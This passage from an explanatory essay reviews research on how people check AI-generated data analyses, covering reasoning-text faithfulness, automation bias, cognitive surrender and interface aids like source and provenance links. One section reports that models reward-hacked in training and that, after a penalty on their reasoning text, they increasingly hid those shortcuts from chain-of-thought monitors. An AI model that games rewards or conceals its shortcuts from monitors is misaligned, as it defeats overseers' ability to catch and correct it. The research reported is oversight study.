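One model, GPT-OSS-120B, never mentioned a hint in any of its 819 final answers. The gap between reasoning and final answers is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in long reasoning than in a short answer. The prompt also asked only for a choice between options, so the answers had little need to include an explanation.

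Still, a manager who sees only the final answer will miss some of what the reasoning contains, and the full reasoning is often unavailable. Hao and colleagues tested only open models because companies with closed models do not publish the full reasoning.

### Following the reasoning text

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people understand how a model uses its reasoning text when they can read all of it. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, each solved 15 school maths problems. The researchers split the reasoning into sentences, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. They switched off the randomness in the model's output, so that only the deletion could change the result. Their definition is

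sentence c influences sentence t if M(question, sentences before t) ≉ M(question, sentences before t except c)

where M is the sentence the model writes next and ≉ means that the two versions differ in meaning. Another AI model rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. Pairs rated 2 or lower counted as different and pairs rated 8 or higher as the same, and the researchers did not use the cases in between.

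Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions each. Every question showed a maths problem and the model's reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the only one of the four whose deletion would change the target sentence. As a clue, they saw the beginning of the sentence that would replace the target.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how many metres he runs in total. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." These were the options:

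- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the number. Without B, the model could still read the 60 metres in the problem, so it wrote much the same sentence. Without C, it began "So first, maybe I should find". C, the phrase about breaking the problem down, contains no information about James, but it presumably led the model to list the facts one by one.

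Participants averaged 29.0%, about two more correct answers out of 50 than the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, nor did people who used AI often, and slower answers were no more accurate. Scores averaged 37.8% on DeepSeek's texts but only 20.9% on Qwen's. That is below chance, so something in Qwen's texts must have drawn readers to the wrong sentences.

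Levy and colleagues also checked whether a crowd would do better. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. The abstract gives the accuracy of these popular choices as 42%, while the results section gives 40%. Only 40% passes the GRIM test, because 40% of 25 is 10 and 42% is 10.5. The 42% would fit 21 correct out of all 50 questions, but the results section gives 40% for those too. Getting 10 out of 25 right is only weak evidence that the crowd beat guessing, since random choices would do at least as well about 7% of the time.

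The test is weaker evidence about how well readers spot false findings than the 29% might suggest, because the models solved all the problems correctly and there were none to spot. The definition of influence is also narrower than what most people mean by a reason. The only reason B didn't count as an influence in the sprint problem was that the same information was available elsewhere, and a reader who thought the model needed to know the length of a sprint was right.

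In another problem, the model worked out a discounted price and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this question depended on an earlier calculation, but it depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without those words, the model went straight to its conclusion. A reader could hardly have guessed this, but could still have checked every calculation in the text.

A separate experiment, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), did plant mistakes in the reasoning that people read. Readers' trust in the model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and they rarely noticed a missing step. Virk and Liu's business staff also had trouble noticing omissions. In the manager's case, the missing step might be the one that picks out the cancellations, and the manager would readily agree with the 34% figure.

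### What explanations are good for

Mayne and colleagues make the best case for a model's own explanations. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's verdict and explanation. Other AI models then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

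gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in predictions. For example, if predictions were 70% correct without the explanation and 79% correct with it, the gain would be 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, that had reached the same verdict. So models' explanations seem to contain information about the models' criteria that an outsider's would not, unlike the explanations of the people Nisbett and Wilson described.

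Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all the predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its stated principle was to avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human participants also predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions more accurately after reading its explanation of the original answer. An explanation could similarly help the manager predict whether the system would treat "my parcel never came" as late delivery, but it would not show that the system had applied that rule to 500 comments.

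Reasoning text can be more useful for that second question, because the model writes it during the work and it can form part of the trace. If it contains "the file is empty, so I will assume about a third", the manager has strong evidence of a fabricated finding, even without knowing which sentence influenced which. But that sentence can be hard to find. The models in Young's study typically wrote between about 800 and 3,800 word fragments for a single multiple-choice question, and a whole analysis could take far more.

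An automated monitor can read all of an AI's reasoning text, also called its chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes an AI monitor that looked for reward hacking in programming tasks. Reward hacking means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only the agent's actions and output, and GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model, o3-mini.

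### How training can hide a shortcut

A monitor can only find what the model writes down, and training can change what the model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning text as well. The model's use of terms related to shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

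Google's safety report on the model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model. Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common during training. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning text, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty on the text caused the change.

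Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents give a misleading picture of how current models behave. Avoiding penalties on the reasoning text may not be enough. In the simple experiments in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model only for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output, and the mentions disappeared from its reasoning too. This damage is not inevitable, though. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* reports that earlier studies of whether training makes reasoning harder to monitor had inconsistent results.

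The Google figures allow a rough estimate of how much a reasoning text with no confession should raise a reader's confidence in a finding. Suppose that confessions were as common for unsupported findings as for those shortcuts, that they never appeared for real findings, and that a monitor caught every one. A text with no confession would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.112, or about 8.9, at the start of the run and 1 ÷ 0.364, or about 2.7, at the end. If 80% of findings were real, such a text would raise the probability that a finding was real from 80% to 97% at the start but only to 92% at the end. A manager who skimmed the same texts and missed half of the confessions should be only 88% confident after finding none at the start, and 85% at the end.

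## Why readers seldom check

Skimming the reasoning text is a weak check, but many readers, like the participants in *Vibe Visualizing*, hardly check at all. The manager could open the file of customer comments but has other work to do.

### Two ways to go wrong with an automated aid

Psychologists encountered this problem in aviation, when computers began to monitor instruments that pilots used to watch themselves. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer that tracked the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to point out an event, its users tended to miss the event even though the gauges showed it (an *omission* error). When it recommended the wrong action, they tended to follow the recommendation even if instruments they knew to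 be fully reliable contradicted it (a *commission* error). People without the computer did better at the monitoring. Both errors reflect *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself.

The manager could make either error. Suppose the upload cut off half of the comments and the report doesn't mention it. A manager who fails to notice that the totals are too small makes an omission error. A manager who signs a contract with a new courier after the report gives the 34% figure and recommends the change makes a commission error. Distrusting the recommendation might prevent the commission error but not the omission error.

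Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the experiments on both problems and explains them largely by attention. People monitor an automated system poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. The review finds this in experts as well as beginners. On this account, the manager can miss the AI system's mistakes just by being busy with other work, even without a strong belief in the system.

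Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists made these commission errors while the evidence against the suggestions was on their screens.

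Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a more recent trial, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

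Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given errors in half their cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The loss on the cases with errors was presumably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another experiment, with 223 healthcare professionals, that included a baseline without AI. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below that baseline, while correct advice improved their chances of a right decision roughly tenfold.

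In medicine, the same review notes, people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more if they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. A physician can read the case first, but the manager has no view about the share of cancellations that mention late delivery until reading the report. Verifying that share would mean reading hundreds of comments.

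### Copying wrong answers to puzzles people could solve

If people missed an AI system's mistakes only because checking is difficult, they would catch them whenever they could work out the answer themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Each participant tried seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but a few seconds of arithmetic show that it costs 5.

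Some participants could choose to use a chatbot, GPT-4o, which appeared next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one on each puzzle, with a short justification. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer, 25 points more, and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, 14 points fewer (15 in the abstract). The last two averages include the nearly half of puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

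The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer on their own. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, their accuracy on those puzzles fell by around 27 points.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Their confidence was nearly 12 points higher, while their accuracy over all the puzzles was only about 5 points higher. People who happened to get more wrong suggestions were not clearly less confident than people who got fewer. In the third experiment, where participants rated each answer separately, their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

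Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer without working one out. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator. The experiments recorded people's answers but not their reasoning, so some of those they count as surrendering may have thought about the puzzle and found the chatbot's justification convincing.

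In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on the puzzles with wrong suggestions was 20.4% without a time limit and 12.1% with one.

In the third, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. About half of the 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. If a rejected suggestion counts as a flag, the results also give a value for sensitivity, d′.

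| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Puzzles solved despite a wrong suggestion | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

With payment and feedback, people rejected more than twice as many wrong suggestions and fewer right ones, so they became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong suggestions. The last two rows show, however, that a wrong suggestion lowered people's performance by about 12 points without payment and feedback and by 19 points with them, because people improved even more on the puzzle they solved alone. That comparison is rough, since each participant had only one puzzle without the chatbot.

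Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so it is unclear which one helped. The difference matters outside the laboratory. The manager has an incentive similar to the payment, since a wrong decision about couriers could be expensive and embarrassing, but won't get immediate feedback that the 34% was wrong.

Readers who reject a wrong answer still have to find the right one. Across all three experiments, when people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. A manager who rightly rejects the 34% figure is like the people in that last group, because doubting the figure doesn't tell the manager that the real one is 19%.

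People who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed hard thinking followed fewer wrong suggestions, and people who trusted AI more followed more of them. But Danry and colleagues found no clear protection from reflective thinking in their experiment with news headlines. One likely reason is that thinking hard can solve a puzzle about a bat and a ball but can't establish whether something in the news happened.

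Most data analyses are like the headlines in this respect. With the puzzles, the screen showed everything participants needed to catch the chatbot's mistake, and checking took less than a minute. The experiments therefore show how little people check when checking is easy, and the improvement from payment and feedback may not carry over to readers who have only the report.

### What people say about their own checking

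*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said that it never does. The survey also included an open question about whether, why and how people check its results. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% reported checking at least some of the time, but only 13% wrote that they always do.

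The quarter of respondents who rarely or never check gave reasons that sounded sensible. Some used AI only for things that didn't matter. Others trusted it, in some cases because they had checked at first and found little wrong. Several thought checking defeated the purpose; one was "using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Among respondents who do check, the method mentioned most often was comparing the answer with other sources, usually through a search engine. A search can confirm a date or a medicine's side effect, but not the share of one shop's cancellations that mention late delivery, because no website lists that figure.

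These are also self-reports, which are not always consistent. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, written questions online. Among the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% that they do so selectively, and 11% that they never do. Some of those who said they always verify also described relying on AI summaries without checking them. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey of employees by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which found that 66% rely on AI output without verifying its accuracy. That figure and the American figure of 75% can both be true, because a person can check on some days and not on others. Together they suggest that people who check "at least sometimes" still leave a lot of output unchecked.

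How people decide what to check is a bigger problem than how often they say they check. Of the participants who had come across hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them mainly by poor content, such as inconsistent or plainly wrong answers. One participant verified answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear. In the American survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious. Kelley and colleagues warn that this leads people to skip the check when errors are hard to spot.

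Checking only the answers that look doubtful also distorts what people learn from experience. Someone who has caught five bad answers, all of them clumsy, will reasonably conclude that bad answers are clumsy, because they never noticed the well-written bad ones they accepted. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 findings, checking only the doubtful ones would miss 170 of the 200 unsupported findings. As models write better, people who judge answers by the quality of the writing may conclude that models have almost stopped making things up.

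### Why rare errors are easier to miss

When an AI system makes fewer errors, readers can become more likely to miss those that remain. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%, though the tools were no better hidden. People who seldom found a tool gave up sooner, on average in less time than it took to find one that was there. Airport screeners and radiologists also look for things that are rarely present, which is why some security services insert fake weapons into X-ray images.

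Part of the effect is a sensible response to the odds. In signal detection theory, a reader of given sensitivity makes the least costly mix of mistakes with a bias of

c = ln[(share real ÷ share unsupported) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a reader with a d′ of 1, for whom the two kinds of mistake cost the same. If half of the findings are unsupported, the best bias is 0 and the reader catches 69% of them. If 10% are unsupported, the best bias is 2.2 and the reader catches under 5%. At 5%, the reader catches fewer than one in a hundred. With such a weak ability to tell findings apart, nearly every flag would be a false alarm, so it's better to flag almost nothing.

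The costs are rarely equal, though. If missing an unsupported finding costs $1,000 and a false alarm costs $50 in time, the best bias at a 5% error rate returns to about 0, and the reader should catch about 71% of unsupported findings. A reader used to good reports may drift towards accepting everything without considering these costs.

The analogy with visual search is limited because the tool is in the picture, and a person who looks long enough will see it, but nothing in the sentence about late delivery corresponds to the tool. The research on rare targets applies more directly to someone who has found nothing wrong in the last thirty traces and opens another to look for a skipped step.

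### The cost of a check and the case for deferring

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is, how often the check would catch it, and what the error would cost:

average gain from checking = error rate × share of errors caught × loss − cost of the check

Suppose that 5% of a system's findings are unsupported, that acting on one costs the shop $1,000, and that a check costs $30 in staff time and catches 70% of the unsupported findings. The check then prevents 0.05 × 0.70 × $1,000, or $35, of losses on average. After its own cost, $5 is left. Here is what happens if one of the assumptions changes:

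| Assumption changed | Loss prevented | Gain after the $30 cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $35 | $5 |
| 2% of findings unsupported | $14 | −$16 |
| 15% of findings unsupported | $105 | $75 |
| Check catches 30% | $15 | −$15 |
| Loss of $200 | $7 | −$23 |
| Loss of $10,000 | $350 | $320 |

The $5 gain falls by about half if the check also wrongly flags one real finding in twenty and each false alarm costs $50 to sort out. On these figures, the survey respondents who don't check unimportant results are right, and so would be a busy manager who let a minor finding through.

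Shaw and Nave agree that surrender "is not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Their data support this. In the first experiment the chatbot was right about half the time, so a participant who copied it blindly would have scored around 50%, slightly better than the average person working alone. If people had followed it just as readily at other levels of accuracy, access to it would have raised the average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Hardwig similarly defends trusting experts on the grounds that a person who insists on working everything out alone will often end up with worse beliefs.

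But the argument needs a reasonable estimate of the error rate, which the manager will struggle to get. Published test results differ enormously between systems, and most tests count flawed papers or runs instead of flawed sentences. The manager knows only about the errors that came to light, so a true rate of 15% could easily feel like 2%. In the example, that would make a check worth $75 seem to waste $16.

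The calculation also treats each finding separately, but errors in different findings often share a cause. If the system never picked out the cancellations, every finding about cancellations in the report is wrong. Suppose there are ten such findings, each of which could cost $1,000, and a 5% chance that the system missed this step. One $30 check of the step, with the same 70% chance of catching the fault, prevents $350 of losses on average. Somebody who considered only one finding would expect the check to prevent $35 of losses and think it hardly worth doing.

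The person who saves the $30 must also bear the loss, or at least take it into account. An analyst under pressure to finish saves the time, but the shop pays for the wrong courier. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked because they were answerable for the result or would look foolish if a client found a mistake.

Accepting a finding without checking it can be sensible, but it doesn't make the finding any more certain. A manager who skips the check at a 5% error rate should still be only 95% sure, but when people used the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's study, their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy. Colleagues who later see the 34% figure on a slide will probably assume that the manager has checked it, and they may use it for a decision worth far more than $1,000.

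## Which interface signals help readers catch errors

Readers who seldom check analyses on their own might catch more errors with help from the interface. Designers have tried general warnings, search results, links to sources, coloured highlighting, visible code, and links from a number to the calculation behind it. Each should lower belief in false findings without lowering belief in true ones, which would show better sensitivity rather than just a shift in response bias.

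### General warnings

The easiest signal to add is a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested one on 419 people in the United States. Each person read 18 answers to general questions: six true, six with a minor error and six with a major one. GPT-3.5 generated all the answers, including the deliberate errors. In one set, the true answer described something as white, the version with a minor error called it a "pale violet hue", and the version with a major error called it neon green. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a notice that it might contain inaccurate information. The table shows how accurate participants thought the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

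| Type of answer | Without notice | With notice |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor error | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major error | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The notice passes the test, but its effect was small. With it, people rated 32% of minor errors as inaccurate, up from 25%, so they still missed about two in three. They were also no less willing to share the false answers.

Every answer had the same notice, so readers couldn't use it to tell which ones were wrong. It presumably worked by prompting people to compare each answer with what they already knew. The manager has no such knowledge about the 34% figure, so a notice next to it could only make the manager warier of the whole report. The business staff in Virk and Liu's study saw a more forceful warning with every task and still missed serious flaws. The experiment took only about 16 minutes, whereas people who use AI at work see such notices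 every day and may stop reading them.

### Search results and source links

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 participants each rate nine answers, again a mix of true answers, answers with minor errors and answers with major errors. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of it.

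| Type of answer | No search results | Supplied results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered belief in the false answers. Supplied results left belief in the true answers unchanged, and people's own searches raised it slightly. The gap in belief between true answers and answers with minor errors roughly doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches. But even people who had searched still rated answers with minor errors 3.42 on average, on the believing side of the scale.

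The search results probably helped because about nine in ten sets contained a correct answer, but a search for the 34% figure would find nothing.

Participants also rated the AI itself lower when they had search results, at about 3.3 compared with 3.55 without them. A company that helps users find errors may therefore make its product look worse.

Many AI systems attach source links to their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three source links, or with both. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy when Theta was right and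 their accuracy when it was wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

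Source links alone lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. Agreement with right answers rose by 6 points, although that rise could be due to chance. Source links therefore helped readers tell wrong answers from right ones, but adding an explanation brought agreement with wrong answers almost back to its original level.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link, and 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still answered incorrectly most of the time, but they were right more often (37.0%) than people who had sources and opened none (24.2%). Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may be partly because more careful people were more likely to do so.

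### Explanations

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased readers' agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they did not help readers catch errors. Steyvers and colleagues found something similar when they lengthened explanations.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. In its main example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route.

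Most explanations are more like a list of the factors that counted most in the AI's decision than like the drawn route. Such a list may be accurate and still leave the reader unable to tell whether the decision was right. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to whether an explanation helps someone make a decision.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanation allowed readers to verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, this happened in only three, and in those, people did just as well without the explanation if they saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, presumably knowing the results. The categories are also not clear-cut, since they counted written rationales as verifiable in some studies and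 not in others.

For the manager, a paragraph about how the system counted comments would be like the list of factors. A list of the 170 comments would be closer to the drawn route, because the manager could read some and check whether they mention late delivery and come from customers who cancelled. The list could show that at least 170 comments qualify, but not that the system found every one that does.

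An explanation can also help readers catch an error by contradicting itself. In the experiment with Theta, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since readers can see from the text alone that something is wrong.

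Even so, people accepted about seven in ten of these self-contradictory answers. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, so something else about those questions may explain the difference. None of the correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a harmless slip would make people reject a true finding.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared an explanation with the source material. They asked 162 people to check facts, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly taken from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% were wrong. One group had the full article, a second had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an explanation written by an AI model.

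The published results give the share of all answers that people accepted and the share they judged correctly. With 30% of answers wrong, these two figures are enough to work out how often people accepted a wrong answer:

share of wrong answers accepted = (share accepted − share judged correctly + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | True answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
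|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 40% |

The explanations nearly halved the share of wrong answers that people caught. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, at about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanation, though these are rough estimates from group averages. The explanations mostly shifted response bias towards acceptance. The three paragraphs saved time without that effect, but people who used them rejected a few more true answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain everything needed to confirm an answer.

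### Uncertainty highlighting

Some interfaces mark the parts of an answer that the model is least sure of, so that readers know where to look. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of doing this. Their 192 participants had degrees but no medical jobs. Each judged eight answers by GPT-4o-mini to hard medical questions, of which four were right and four wrong, and could open links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of the participants saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw one of these displays:

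- a bar with a single score for the whole answer, which the model had estimated itself
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score
- red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had been less certain

The shading used the probabilities the model assigned to each word as it wrote:

uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp[(1/k) × Σ log pᵢ]

Here k is the number of fragments the word consists of, and pᵢ is the probability of each fragment.

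| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays clearly changed accuracy. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI by about 6 points whether it was right or wrong, so people trusted the AI more but were no better at telling when it was wrong.

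The diagram of arguments had the side effect of making people consult outside evidence less, although such evidence had helped in the other experiments. People who saw the diagram opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. One of them saw no need to verify because the AI had summarised "all key information".

Word probabilities might work better for fabricated numbers than for medical facts. A model that copies 170 from a program's output should give each digit a probability near 1, while one that makes up a percentage might be as likely to write 31 or 36 as 34. The experiment didn't test this. Word probabilities would probably miss a misattributed number, because the model copies it from a real result with high probability.

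Another common method is to ask the model the same question several times and treat varying answers as a sign of uncertainty. According to *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a way of scoring separate parts of an answer, such methods give their lowest uncertainty to errors the model repeats every time. The paper also warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked.

### Code and editable steps

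Some AI systems let users see the code the system ran. This code shows much more about what happened to the data than a written explanation does, but only to someone who can read it.

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar et al., 2024) tested whether a better layout would help people check an AI's analysis. The 18 participants all wrote Python and analysed data regularly. Each did two tasks with an ordinary chat assistant and two with each of two new designs. One design worked through the task step by step, showing editable assumptions next to the code for each step. The other set out all its assumptions, then a plan, then the code.

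The researchers chose tasks that the AI always got wrong. For example, when someone asked for popular Korean dramas with only one genre, it included dramas whose genre was "Unknown". Participants knew that their job was to find such mistakes, but they still declared 31 of 108 tasks finished with an error left in. These were 13 of 36 tasks with the ordinary assistant, 10 of 36 with the full plan and 8 of 36 with the step-by-step design. Participants did better with the new designs, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

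Participants did find analyses easier to verify with both new designs and felt more in control. But feeling able to check an analysis is different from finding its errors, as Nguyen's account of clarity would suggest. The experiment also can't show whether readers believe true findings, because the AI's first attempt was always wrong.

These participants still checked mainly by reading code, which the manager can't do. In Virk and Liu's second survey, clearer steps in ordinary language made little difference to how well participants caught most flaws.

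### Links from a number to its calculation

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a provenance display designed for people who don't read code. When a reader points at a number, a panel opens with the steps and results that produced it.

One example is a report that 31.3% of an online shop's mobile visitors from South Africa drop out between adding something to a cart and reaching the checkout. It isn't clear whether that means 31.3% of all these visitors or only of those who added something to a cart. The panel shows that 67.3% of these visitors added something to a cart and 36% reached the checkout. The difference is 31.3 percentage points, so the reported figure is a share of all these visitors. Of those who added something to a cart, about 47% (31.3 ÷ 67.3) dropped out.

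To make this possible, the system requires the model to work with the data through ready-made functions, such as one that selects visitors by country, rather than writing its own code. The software stores each step and result in a table. When the model writes a number into its answer, it attaches a reference to the table cell the number came from. The panel then displays what the software recorded in that cell, not the model's description of its work.

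Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each. Participants rated ten statements about an online shop's data, one at a time. A third saw only the text, a third also saw the code and its output, and a third saw the provenance panel. All the statements were true in the first experiment, and four were false in the second. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −3 to +3, with standard deviations in brackets.

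| Rating | Text only | Code | Provenance links |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: all statements true** | | | |
| Accuracy of true statements | +0.93 (1.16) | +2.44 (0.54) | +2.55 (0.53) |
| Overall reliability | +1.10 (1.45) | +2.40 (0.56) | +2.60 (0.62) |
| Own understanding of the steps | +1.00 (1.72) | +1.47 (1.74) | +2.40 (0.86) |
| **Experiment 2: four of ten false** | | | |
| Accuracy of true statements | +1.11 (0.95) | +2.40 (0.72) | +2.79 (0.29) |
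| Accuracy of false statements | +1.63 (1.05) | +0.03 (1.29) | −2.17 (1.15) |
| Overall reliability | +1.37 (0.96) | +1.80 (0.81) | +0.77 (1.59) |
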